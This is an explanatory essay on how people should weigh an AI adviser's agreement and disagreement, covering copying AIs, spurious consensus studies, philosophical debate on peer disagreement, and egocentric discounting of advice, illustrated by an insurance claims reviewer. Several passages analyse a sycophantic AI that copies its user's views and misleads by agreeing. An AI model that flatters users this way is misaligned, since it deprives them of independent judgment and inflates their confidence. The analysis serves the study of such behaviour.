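The last column shows how much agreement supports a single claim. Before she sees the AI's answer, the odds that she is right are 70 to 30. Agreement multiplies those odds by the chance that the AI would agree if she were right, divided by the chance that it would agree if she were wrong. For an independent AI, that is 80%/20% = 4, which gives the same 90% as before. The copying AI agrees on 90% of the claims she gets right (the copied half, plus 80% of the rest) and 60% of the claims she gets wrong (the copied half, plus 20% of the rest). Its agreement therefore multiplies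 her odds by only 90%/60% = 1.5, to 105 to 30, so she should be 78% confident.

A copying rate of 0.5 is plausible. At that rate, the AI agrees with 60% of her wrong views, close to the 63.7% average that Wang and colleagues measured, though they tested older models on questions that weren't about insurance claims.

Each disagreement with this AI is as informative as one with an independent AI. This AI contradicts her only when it has judged the claim for itself, so her answer is still right in only 37% of their disagreements. But they disagree on 19% of claims instead of 38%, so if she switched to the AI's answer every time they disagreed, she would be right on 75% of claims instead of 80%.

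Copying can also make an AI more accurate. If the reviewer were right 90% of the time, the copying AI would be right 85% of the time instead of 80%. But the extra accuracy comes from repeating what she already knew, so it doesn't help her.

### Whether people notice

People might protect themselves by trusting agreement less when they know it isn't independent. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) tested this. Participants estimated the calories in foods, such as a cup of yogurt, and said how confident they were. They then saw three other people's estimates, revised their own, and could bet on being right. On half the trials, an on-screen notice said the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, it said they were the ones in the pool closest to the participant's own estimate (notices quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo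 Chamber Confidence*).

The three closest estimates out of 100 will usually be near whatever the participant said, so they provide almost no confirmation. Yet participants became more confident after seeing these estimates but not after seeing the random ones. They bet on 58% of the trials with the closest estimates and 42% of the trials with random ones. In a conference abstract on the experiments, Yaniv and colleagues report that people were more accurate after independent (random) opinions but more confident after dependent (closest) ones, even though they knew how each set had been chosen.

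A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked whether the notices or the opinions caused the difference. The opinions probably did, because the closest estimates agreed with the participant by design. The notice gave people a reason to ignore that agreement, but they mostly didn't. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to how consistent opinions are and neglect how they are related.

People often give several advisers no more weight than one. Psychologist Hugo Mercier suggested in a comment on Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's *Exploiting the wisdom of others* that this might protect them when all the advisers got their idea from the same source. Yaniv replied that his results indicated the opposite, since correlated opinions had influenced people more than independent ones. He added that his participants had no reason to suspect the advisers of colluding.

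Yousif et al. (2019) found that people were as confident in a consensus that rested on a single original source as in one that rested on several, even just after they had said that the second kind is more believable. They did discount the single source when the reports concerned events that someone had witnessed directly. Koehler and Beauregard's students were also partly aware of the problem. When asked how much the adviser had influenced them, their most common answer was the top of the scale, yet they still trusted the adviser more than the students who had guessed first did.

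Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports on experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai and her team in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used the evidence to reach their conclusions. Someone comparing two chatbots usually can't find this out. She doesn't know which texts the models learned from, or whether she has read the same ones.

### When the shared source is good

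Dependence may seem harmless if the shared source is good. If the reviewer and the AI both follow an accurate manual, they will agree because they are both right, and it would be odd to trust their answer less because they used the same manual.

Suppose the manual gives the right answer on 95% of claims, and the reviewer and the AI each read it correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated misreadings. Alone, she is right on 86% of claims. She and the AI agree on 82% of claims, and they are right on about 94% of those. So the AI's agreement is useful, mostly as a check that she hasn't misread the manual. If she wrongly treated the two judgments as independent, she would be about 97% confident, which is only slightly too high. But no number of AIs reading the same manual could raise her accuracy above 95%.

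If the manual is instead out of date and right on only 60% of claims, she and the AI still agree on 82% of claims, because agreement depends only on how well they read it. But the answer they agree on is now right about 60% of the time, barely better than the 58% she would get alone. Since her agreement rate with the AI is the same with either manual, she needs some other reason to think the manual is accurate before she can know that the dependence is harmless.

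## Is it circular to count a disagreement as the AI's mistake?

An AI that sometimes copies its user gives her better evidence when it disagrees with her than when it agrees. But she can learn from a disagreement only if she allows that she might be the one who is wrong. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that the insurer should pay for a knee scan, and the AI rejects the claim. She might reason like this:

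1. The insurer should pay this claim.
2. The AI rejected it.
3. So the AI made a mistake.
4. So the AI is less reliable than she thought.
5. So its rejection of this claim carries little weight, and she can stay as sure as she was.

Steps 1 and 2 imply step 3, since a yes-or-no question has only one right answer. Step 4 is reasonable, because a mistake is some evidence of unreliability. But she was only 90% sure of step 1, and the AI's rejection is evidence against it. At step 5 she dismisses that evidence because the AI is unreliable, but her only reason for thinking it unreliable assumes that step 1 is true. She would have gone through the same steps even if the AI had been right.

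Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for years, mostly with human advisers in mind. They disagree about whether it is always circular.

### Keeping score without results

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends who watch the same long series of horse races and judge who won each one, without ever learning the official results. One of them starts out thinking they are equally good judges, but whenever they disagree, she is 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she will think she was right in about 70 of them and her friend in about 30, and she will be extremely confident that she is the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because she has only compared their two lists of winners. Kelly points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the friend could use the same races to reach the opposite conclusion.

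Counting a disagreement as the AI's mistake, with only your own judgment as evidence, is what philosophers call bootstrapping. Elga compares it to testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, seeing red, and counting that as a success. He concludes that when two people who regard each other as equally reliable disagree, each should think the other just as likely to be right.

A calculation gives the same result if the reviewer is as unsure of herself as she is of the AI. Suppose each of them is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to be guessing, which on yes-or-no questions means being right 50% of the time. After one disagreement, the chance that the AI is 90% accurate falls from 50% to 40%, and so does the chance that she is. After ten disagreements in a row, both chances are about 33%. At least one of them is almost certainly guessing, but she can't tell which.

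Elga's general rule is that a person's confidence after a disagreement should match the chance of being right that she would have given herself, before working on the question, in a disagreement of that kind. That chance isn't always 50%. If she knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day is hot, she may be 80% confident that the friend is wrong. The rule can also count against her, as it does for the reviewer who is right on 70% of claims and should give way to an independent AI that is right on 80%.

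### What she may hold against the AI

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* turns the point into a principle he calls Independence. Someone deciding how much weight to give a contrary opinion shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led to her own. Without some rule like this, Christensen argues, a non-expert could dismiss even a large number of experts by concluding that each must be mistaken because they contradicted her.

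Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill that two friends split in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have disagreed like this before, and a calculator has shown each of them to be right equally often. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and end up not much surer of it than of $45. He adds that even most philosophers who reject his general view agree with him about this case.

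Independence still allows the reviewer to count facts about how she and the AI reached their answers, such as that senior staff have audited her decisions and confirmed nearly all of them, or that the file contains handwritten notes, which she knows the AI often misreads. She may also reopen the file. If she finds that the AI has summarised another patient's records, she may count that too, because it played no part in her first judgment. She may not count the mere fact that the AI's answer differs from the one she thinks is right.

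### Answers that seem absurd

Independence looks too strict when the other answer is ridiculous. Elga credits Christensen with another restaurant example, in which one friend calculates a share of $28 for a modest dinner and the other gets $280. It would be odd for the first friend to treat the two answers as equally likely.

Elga replies that she may favour her own answer, because before doing any arithmetic she would have expected to be right in most disagreements where the other person's answer struck her as insane. But if the friend finds her answer just as insane, and each side has been right about equally often in earlier disputes of that kind, her confidence in her own answer should return to 50%.

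Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that how much a disagreement should matter to a person depends partly on how confident she was justified in being and partly on what she knows about her own situation. Christensen reports that Lackey takes cases of very high justified confidence as a reason to give up Independence, because in those cases the person's own reasoning seems to be what lets her dismiss the other answer.

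He disagrees, and his reply depends on explaining the disagreement. Suppose she works out her share on paper, checks it several times with a calculator and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Two people who check this carefully will almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, or drunk, or was only pretending to check. She can rule these out for herself much more easily than for her friend, so her own answer is more likely to be right. She could have made this argument before seeing the bill, so it doesn't assume the answer is $43. When they do the sum in their heads, the likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which she can't rule out for herself.

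The reviewer can sometimes argue the same way about an AI. If the AI rejects a claim that she has checked three times, the file may have failed to load for the AI, and she knows that it loaded for her. Elga's reply is harder for her to use. She would need to know how often she has turned out to be right when an AI's verdict struck her as absurd, and she could have learned that only from outcome feedback. Without that feedback, her feeling that the verdict is absurd is only very strong confidence in her own answer, which the AI's verdict has put in question.

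### When her reading of the evidence is better

Kelly thinks Elga's view leaves out what the evidence actually supports. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which justifies 20% confidence in some claim. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and it no longer matters that one of them read the evidence correctly. On Kelly's "total evidence" view, what each should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on the other's opinion, so the one who read it correctly should move less than halfway. Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to the disagreement alone, and that the person who misread the evidence still has that mistake to correct.

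Kelly answers the horse races by saying that he never proposed being 70% confident in every disagreement. A person should sometimes think that the other is probably wrong, and sometimes that she herself is, depending on the evidence in each case. In his example, a student respects a classmate after their first seminar. Over the semester they disagree often, and the classmate's answers to objections seem weak. If they really are weak, Kelly thinks, the student may reasonably conclude that the classmate is the poorer judge, even though her only evidence comes from the questions they dispute.

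He admits that this may be hard to distinguish from a case where the student is too dogmatic to see that the answers are good. This is a serious limitation for the reviewer. Kelly's view allows her to think less of the AI for disagreeing with her if she reads files better than it does, but not if she reads them worse. Without outcome feedback, she may not know which is true.

Kelly's view is more useful when the AI gives reasons, because the reviewer can check whether the rule it cites exists, or whether the sentence it quotes is in the file. If she has only the two verdicts, Kelly mostly agrees with Elga. In one of his examples, two people add up ten numbers in their heads as someone calls them out, and they get 5,863 and 5,883. They have forgotten the individual numbers, so the two totals are the only evidence left, and neither person has a reason to prefer their own.

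### Moral and political questions

Elga's argument gives much less protection on moral and political questions. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think Beth is usually wrong about such things, so Elga says she needn't treat Beth as an equal on abortion. He accepts that, in practice, people will defer most to advisers who already share their views on related matters.

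If that is right, someone who asks an AI about abortion may judge it partly by whether it agrees with her about souls and rights. Elga would still want her to listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, but she could reasonably give little weight to the AI's disagreement itself.

Christensen doubts that Ann has so little to go on in judging Beth. She knows, independently of their dispute, that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Kelly objects that Elga's argument makes the order in which Ann learns things matter. If she hears about the disagreements first, she may decline to treat Beth as an equal. If she first hears about the many moral questions on which they agree, she will accept Beth as an equal, and under Elga's argument she can't then change her mind because of the disagreements. The order shouldn't matter, since she ends up knowing the same things either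 way.

### How much one disagreement should change

A probability calculation can justify lowering the reviewer's opinion of the AI after a disagreement. Suppose an audit has shown that when she feels 90% sure, she is right 90% of the time. She thinks the AI is equally likely to be accurate (right on 90% of claims) or guessing (right on 50%). Her judgments and the AI's are independent.

Now take 1,000 claims that she is 90% sure the insurer should pay, and suppose that an accurate AI handles half of them and a guessing AI the other half. The AIs will reject these numbers of claims:

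| | Accurate AI | Guessing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, but deserved payment | 45 | 225 |
| Rejected, and didn't deserve payment | 45 | 25 |

Of the 340 rejected claims, 270 deserved payment, so after a rejection she should be about 79% sure that the insurer should pay. The accurate AI issued only 90 of the 340 rejections, so the chance that she is dealing with the accurate AI falls from 50% to about 26%. Steps 1 to 4 of her original argument were roughly right, as long as she treats step 1 as probable rather than certain.

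The mistake comes if she then takes the 26% and uses it to reinterpret the same rejection. An AI with a 26% chance of being accurate is right about 61% of the time on average, compared with the 70% she assumed at first. Starting again from 90% and treating the rejection as coming from a 61% AI, she gets

(0.9 × 0.39) / (0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.61) = 85%

The 79% already reflects that the AI is probably a poor one. If she knew the AI was accurate, its rejection would bring her down to 50%, and if she knew it was guessing, she would stay at 90%. Weighting those figures by the probabilities that the AI is accurate (26%) or guessing (74%) gives 79%. She lowered her opinion of the AI because of the rejection and then used that lower opinion to reinterpret the rejection, so she counted the same evidence twice.

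She would be justified in reaching 85% if the AI had also rejected a second, unrelated claim that she was 90% sure about. So counting one disagreement twice has the same effect as adding a second one that never happened.

The table below gives the results for other starting levels of confidence.

| How sure she was | How sure she should be after the AI disagrees | Chance that the AI is accurate | How sure she is if she double counts |
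|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| 90% | 79% | 26% | 85% |
| 99% | 98% | 18% | 99% |

If she had no opinion of her own, the disagreement gives her no information about the AI. The surer she was, the less she should trust the AI afterward, so people are right in their tendency to count a disagreement more heavily when they feel sure. The bottom row is close to the case of the $280 bill, where she hardly needs to change her mind and should lose most of her trust in the AI. But even if she were completely certain, the chance that the AI is accurate would fall only to about 17%, because an accurate AI also makes mistakes.

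### Two reviewers, one verdict

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng build an economic theory on this kind of double counting, which they call pre-screening. A pre-screener first uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then uses the same statements again to form her beliefs about the subject. They argue that pre-screening is why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts to trust.

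The insurance example shows how this could happen. Suppose a second reviewer is 90% sure that the insurer should *refuse* the knee scan. The two reviewers then put the chance that payment is correct at 90% and 10%, which is 80 points apart. Both see the AI's rejection. If they update correctly, they move to 79% and 5%, and the gap narrows to about 75 points. If they both double count, they move to 85% and 4%, and the gap widens to about 82 points.

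Even the two careful reviewers now disagree about the AI. The first gives it a 26% chance of being accurate, and the second gives it 62%. Neither has made a mistake, since they started with different reasons. So two people can rate the same AI very differently without either of them reasoning in a circle.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hsiaw and Cheng predict that first impressions of an expert's credibility lead to long-lasting disagreement, and that too little trust is hard to undo. These predictions come from a theory, not from findings about people using AI, but they suggest that an AI that contradicts its user early on may have trouble regaining trust, even if it was right.

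### Many disagreements in a row

A long run of disagreements can justifiably restore the confidence that a single disagreement took away. Christensen gives the example of a woman who has good reason to believe that her almanac is right 98% of the time, because she bought it from a reliable publisher. She thinks that 99 in every 100 other almanacs are just as good, but that the remaining one is right only 1% of the time. She then compares hers with a stranger's.

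If the facts are yes-or-no and the almanacs' errors are independent, one contradiction should reduce her confidence in her almanac's answer from 98% to about 60%. If the stranger's almanac also contradicts hers on a second, unrelated fact, it is probably the bad one, and her confidence in the first answer should go back up to 93%. After a third contradiction, it should be above 99%. (Christensen's own example has 17 contradictions, which is far more than she needs.)

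She never looks up a fact elsewhere, but her reasoning isn't circular, because she had better evidence about her own almanac than about the stranger's before she compared them. In the same way, a reviewer with a good audit record could reasonably conclude that a newly installed AI was faulty if it contradicted her on a dozen simple claims in a row. A reviewer who knew as little about her own reliability as about the AI's couldn't reasonably conclude this.

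The reviewer therefore needs a basis for her 90% other than how certain she feels. If she is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure, then after the AI's rejection she should be 50% sure, not 79%. Checking more claims wouldn't correct this, even without double counting, because an overconfident reviewer would keep counting her own mistakes as the AI's.

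## Why people give their own view more weight than advice

A reviewer who has good reason to be 90% sure of a decision should become less sure when an AI contradicts her. Psychologists have found that people in such cases usually adjust their views less than they should. In this pattern, called egocentric discounting, people give their own initial judgment more weight than an adviser's answer, and more than the relative accuracy of the two justifies.

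The reviewer who moved her payment estimate from $1,000 to $1,100 after seeing the AI's $1,400 had a weight of advice of 0.25, but that number alone doesn't show that she discounted the AI. Jaquiery explains in *Context of advice*, another chapter of the thesis on advice-taking, that the best way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision. Precision is the inverse of the variance, which is the average squared error if the estimates aren't biased. For two independent estimates this gives

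best weight of advice = her variance / (her variance + the AI's variance)

If she and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, so 0.25 is too low. If the AI's errors are typically half the size of hers, its variance is a quarter of hers and the best weight is 0.8. If its errors are typically twice the size of hers, the best weight is 0.2, so 0.25 is slightly too high. Jaquiery warns that many experiments don't give enough detail to work out the best weight, so a low weight of advice isn't always evidence of discounting.

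### How it differs from similar habits

Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. People first asked whether Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guess a far lower height than people first asked about 45,500 feet. The reviewer's $1,000 could be an anchor of this kind. To test whether anchoring explains why people favour their own estimates, Harvey and Harries (2004) switched the labels, so that people saw the adviser's estimate marked as their own and their own marked as advice. People favoured the number marked as theirs, whereas an anchor should have kept pulling them towards the number they had really given.

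Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting it. A reviewer could discount an AI's advice without this bias. For example, she might give every AI estimate a weight of 0.25, whether it supported a higher or a lower payment, and never look for evidence to support her own view.

People discount advice from other people, including those they know well, so distrust of algorithms does not fully explain why they give their own view more weight. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) had long-term dance partners estimate how professionals had assessed their dancing, and the partners discounted each other's estimates about as much as strangers usually do.

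### The founding experiments

In the 1990s, Harvey and Fischer found that people moved only 20–30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, introduced egocentric discounting to explain such results. They measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. Participants, who estimated the dates of historical events, gave better advisers more weight but discounted both good and poor ones.

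Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a similar experiment without outcome feedback. Thirty students answered 15 questions, such as when the Suez Canal opened. They then saw each question again, with their own answer beside another student's, which a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

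The students and their advisers were about equally accurate, missing the true date by 56 and 50 years on average, so the students should have given the advice a weight of around 0.5. They gave it a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. In one of his earlier studies with Kleinberger, participants saw the correct answer after each question and still discounted advice, at least over a short session.

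Giving the advice too little weight made the students only slightly less accurate. Using it cut their average error by about 20%, from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the error by only another 3–6%, a gain that could have been chance. The formula for combining estimates shows why. If a person's estimate and the advice are independent and equally accurate, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 multiplies the variance by 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, which makes the typical error 22% smaller. Equal weights make it 29% smaller, so a person who moves about a quarter of the way toward the advice gets about three-quarters of the benefit.

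This doesn't carry over to yes-or-no decisions, which have no halfway answer. If the 70%-accurate reviewer adopted the 80%-accurate AI's verdict in a random 27% of their disagreements, her accuracy would rise to only 72.7%, about a quarter of the gain she would get by always adopting it.

### Choosing one answer instead of averaging

People can average a weight of 0.27 without typically moving 27% of the way. In Yaniv's experiment, the weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of answers, 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in only 20%. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people often try to pick the better of the two estimates, either keeping their own or adopting the adviser's.

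People who favor their own estimate lose some of the benefit of averaging it with advice, which takes no skill. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of advice on a game show, explains this benefit through bracketing, which happens when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the fair payment is $1,200, the reviewer says $1,000 and the AI says $1,300. Their errors are $200 and $100, but the average of their estimates, $1,150, is only $50 off. If the AI had said $1,100, both estimates would have been too low, and their average would have been $150 off, halfway between the two errors. So averaging never does worse, on average, than picking one of the two estimates at random, and it does better whenever they bracket the truth.

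Choosing works better than averaging if one party is much more accurate and the reviewer can tell which. Without outcome feedback, she will often have to guess, and she will probably favour herself. (If she and the AI have learned the same mistakes, their estimates will tend to fall on the same side of the truth, and averaging will help less too.)

### Advice that is far from one's own view

Yaniv also tested whether people discount advice more when it is further from their own answer. In one study, 48 students saw real estimates from earlier students, which the computer had selected to be on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. In another, the computer created the advice for 76 students by adding or subtracting 15 to 75 years from whatever they had said. Yaniv split each group in half by how accurate the students' first answers were. These were the mean weights of advice:

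| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice, more accurate students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real advice, less accurate students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Created advice, more accurate students | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Created advice, less accurate students | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more accurate students gave less weight to distant advice in both studies, but the others did so only in the second. Yaniv suggests that knowledgeable people who see a very different answer conclude that the adviser is wrong, while people who know less conclude that they are wrong themselves. Giving distant advice less weight can be sensible for someone whose own guesses are usually close to the truth, since a distant answer is then more likely to be a bad one, but only if she knows her guesses are that accurate.

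The computer made the created advice from the student's own answer, so it contained almost no new information. It reduced the average error only from 65.6 years to 63.4, while real advice reduced it by 20%. The students still gave the created advice a good deal of weight, and the more accurate half gave it about as much weight as real advice.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, point out that sorting advice into three categories by its distance from a person's initial estimate can hide much of the pattern. In six experiments with a wider range of distances, they found that people gave less weight to both very distant and very near advice. With near advice, people often kept their own answer but became more confident in it. A weight of zero can therefore mean that someone ignored the advice or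 took it as confirmation.

Schultze and colleagues also found that people move further towards advice when it is more distant, even though they move a smaller share of the way. Yaniv's figures fit this. Multiplying his average distances by his average weights suggests that the more accurate students moved roughly 8 years towards near advice, 14 towards intermediate advice and 16 towards far advice.

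Studies disagree. According to Jaquiery's review, Hütter and Ache (2016) found in *Seeking advice* that advice far from people's own view influenced them more than advice close to it. Knowledgeable people often seem to discount very distant advice, but no one seems to have established a general rule.

### Three explanations

Yaniv suggests that people favor their own answer because they know the reasons behind it but not the reasons behind the adviser's. The reviewer remembers pricing a similar procedure last week but sees only the AI's figure of $1,400, not the reasons for it. This would explain why students who knew less gave advice more weight, since they could recall fewer reasons for their own answers. It also fits an experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in which people discounted advice less after thinking of reasons it might be right and more after thinking of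 reasons it might be wrong.

Another explanation is that people overrate their own ability, just as most drivers say they are better than average. This fits findings that people discount advice less on difficult tasks, such as guessing someone's weight from a blurred photograph, and more when experimenters make them feel powerful.

Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2011), in *Naïve realism and capturing the "wisdom of dyads"*, argue that people favor their own views because of naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are, so that anyone who disagrees must be mistaken or biased. They asked 82 people for their views on ten political questions, such as whether to remove the words "under God" from the US Pledge of Allegiance, and for estimates of what percentage of other people in the participant pool answered yes. Each person then saw a partner's views and estimates and could revise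 their own estimates. On average, people moved 28.6% of the way towards their partner's estimate.

The participants rated their own estimates as more objective than their partner's, and those who saw a larger difference revised their estimates less toward their partner's. Half of the pairs gave these ratings before revising their estimates, and they gave their partner's estimates more weight than the other pairs did. Liberman and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't rate themselves as more objective merely to justify having ignored their partner.

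People also tended to give a partner's estimate less weight when the partner disagreed with them about the political question itself, except in pairs who rated objectivity first. The same happened in a second study, with 130 Israeli business students, and it persisted after partners had discussed their estimates. How many people want to remove "under God" is a factual question, and someone who disagrees about whether to remove it may well know the answer. She is also likely to err in a different direction, which makes her estimate more useful. Liberman and colleagues didn't control who disagreed with whom, so the result is only a correlation, but it resembles judging an AI's competence by whether one likes its opinions.

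None of the explanations fits all the evidence. Trouche and colleagues (2018), like Harvey and Harries before them, switched the labels on people's own estimates and the advice, and people again favoured whichever number they believed was theirs. The reasons they remembered supported the other number, so access to reasons can't be the whole explanation.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though the feedback about past accuracy was the same in both cases. People evidently know how to average, so not knowing how doesn't seem to be why they ignore advice. They also favoured themselves more than their own ratings of relative ability would justify, so overrating themselves doesn't fully explain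 it either.

Jaquiery raises two problems for naive realism. If people believe that they simply see the truth, it is unclear why they move towards advice at all, or why participants in the Israeli study largely kept a joint estimate after their partner had persuaded them to accept it. The students' average error was 18.4 percentage points before they saw their partner's estimates and 16.8 afterwards. It fell to 15.6 when the pairs had to agree on one answer, and rose only to 15.9 when they could again answer alone. Jaquiery concludes that no single explanation has survived testing.

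### When discounting is reasonable

Jaquiery instead asks when discounting advice would be the best policy. An adviser may be dishonest. If Sally asks her colleague Hanan whether to apply for a promotion, Hanan may discourage her because she wants the job herself. An honest adviser may not know enough or take enough trouble. If Sally asks about a holiday, Hanan won't know Sally's tastes as well as Sally does, and she won't spend hours on research. Advice can also lose information when people communicate it. If Hanan sounds sure about everything, Sally may take her confidence as a sign that she is right in this case.

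None of these problems affects one's own opinion in the same way. Jaquiery therefore suggests that people have evolved, or learned from their culture, a default expectation that advice is worth somewhat less than their own judgment, and that they bring this default into the laboratory even though the advice there is honest. A comment in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar evolutionary argument and adds that people can recover some of the lost benefit of advice by arguing, because an adviser who gives reasons lets the listener check them.

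Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* reports a small supporting experiment. Seventeen people estimated historical dates with two advisers. The instructions said that one would give the best advice possible and the other might sometimes mislead, but the two advisers were identical. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if from the second.

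The experiment shows that people respond sensibly to a warning, but it doesn't show that wariness makes them discount advice when no one has warned them. Participants also seem to have discounted advice from the adviser they trusted. Their own first answers were off by about 19 years on average and the advisers' by about 8, so the best weight to give the advice was roughly 19²/(19² + 8²), or 0.85.

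Jaquiery's defence also doesn't cover people's tendency to give several advisers no more weight than one, which Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) found with two, four and eight advisers. Jaquiery finds this much harder to justify, because general wariness about advice is no reason to treat eight advisers like two.

### Whether the defence applies to AI

Some of Jaquiery's reasons apply to AI advisers. An AI often knows less about the user's situation than she does. For example, the claims reviewer may have had a phone call with the hospital that isn't in the file. A chatbot may also phrase a guess as confidently as a fact, as Hanan does.

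The argument from dishonesty applies less well to a sycophantic AI. A person who misleads someone for her own benefit usually pushes them away from what they would otherwise have done, so discounting her advice limits the damage. A sycophantic AI misleads by agreeing, and discounting doesn't protect against that because the AI's answer is the same as the user's. If the reviewer discounts an AI's disagreements because it sometimes copies her, she gives less weight to the part of its advice that flattery hasn't affected.

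Older studies conflict on whether people discount AI advice as much as human advice. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that people gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of statistical ones. Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that people gave identical stock forecasts less weight when told they came from a statistical model rather than a human expert. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. All of this work predates ChatGPT, and people may think of a forecasting formula differently from a chatbot.

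A more recent experiment also found less discounting of AI. In Kumar, Tham and Steyvers's *Seeing Things Differently* (2025), 275 people estimated the number of objects in a jar, then saw an adviser's estimate of the same jar, often made from a different angle. Some were told that the adviser was a person and others that it was an AI, though all the estimates came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.38–0.39 for "human" advice and 0.46–0.49 for "AI" advice, depending on the shape of the objects. People gave both kinds more weight when the adviser had the better view. They gave both less than the best weight, but came closer to it with the supposed AI.

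So the label alone made people discount the advice less, though the experiment can't show whether this was because they thought the AI was more accurate, more objective or something else. The advice was also a single number, whereas chatbots usually give reasons, as the AI did in the conversations that Jones and colleagues set up. If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount a chatbot's advice even less. That would help only to the extent that the chatbot gives better reasons when its answer is right.

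### When people have no firm view

All these experiments asked people for their own answer first. But people often consult an AI because they don't have an answer, and the evidence suggests that they discount advice much less when their initial judgment is weak. In Yaniv's study with real advice, the less accurate students gave advice a weight of around 0.5. Gino and Moore (2007) and Wang and Du (2018) found less discounting when they blurred the pictures that people had to judge, and Wang and Du found that the blurring worked entirely by lowering people's confidence. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel kept some participants from forming an opinion before they saw other people's estimates, and those participants used the estimates less egocentrically and more accurately.

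According to the formula for the best weight, people whose own errors are larger should give advice more weight, but they can go too far. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave participants estimates labelled as coming from a random number generator. The best weight for these was zero, yet participants moved towards them about as much as towards estimates from human advisers who were not labelled as experts. So someone who gives good advice too little weight can still give worthless advice too much.

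The claims reviewer probably gives the AI's advice little weight on routine claims, where she is confident, and defers to it on unfamiliar ones. Deferring makes sense if the AI is reliable on unfamiliar claims, but her own uncertainty is not evidence that it is, because the same claims may be difficult for the AI too.

If someone has no view of her own, she has nothing to weigh the AI's answer against, and the answer becomes her opinion. Like Koehler and Beauregard's students who saw the adviser's guess first, she may later have trouble working out what she would have thought without it.

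## How people come to trust advisers who agree with them

How much weight someone gives a piece of advice also depends on what she thinks of the adviser. When she doesn't learn which answers were correct, she has to judge the adviser by whether the adviser agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people might do this with an agreement-in-confidence rule. Under this rule, she counts agreements and disagreements, but gives each one more weight when she was sure of her own answer.

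### The agreement-in-confidence rule

For yes-or-no questions, the rule has three steps.

1. Before seeing the adviser's answer, the person gives her own and judges how likely it is to be right. Call this probability p.
2. If the adviser agrees, she gives it a score of p for that question. If it disagrees, she gives it a score of 1 − p.
3. Her estimate of the adviser's accuracy is the average of its scores so far.

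Each score is the chance that the adviser was right, judged only from the person's own answer. Counting agreements is the same procedure with every p set to 100%.

Suppose two AIs check the same five claims, and each agrees with the reviewer on three of them.

| How sure she is | AI A | A's score | AI B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | agrees | 0.95 | disagrees | 0.05 |
| 60% | disagrees | 0.40 | agrees | 0.60 |
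| 90% | agrees | 0.90 | disagrees | 0.10 |
| 55% | disagrees | 0.45 | agrees | 0.55 |
| 70% | agrees | 0.70 | agrees | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.68 | | 0.40 |

If she only counted agreements, she would put both AIs at 60%. With the rule, she puts A at 68% and B at 40%, because B contradicted her on the two claims she was surest about.

Pescetelli and Yeung write that the rule gives people more accurate assessments than counting does. This is true for ranking advisers, but the estimates themselves can be less accurate. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure on half of her claims and guessing on the other half, so she is right 70% of the time. If the AIs judge independently, and as well on her hard claims as on her easy ones, the rule puts an 80%-accurate AI at about 60% and a 60%-accurate one at about 53%. Counting would put them at 62% and 54%, which is slightly closer to the truth. But the rule gives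 an AI 0.5 on every claim where she was guessing, whatever it answers, and this removes a lot of chance variation. She would need about 150 claims with each AI to tell them apart, compared with about 300 if she counted.

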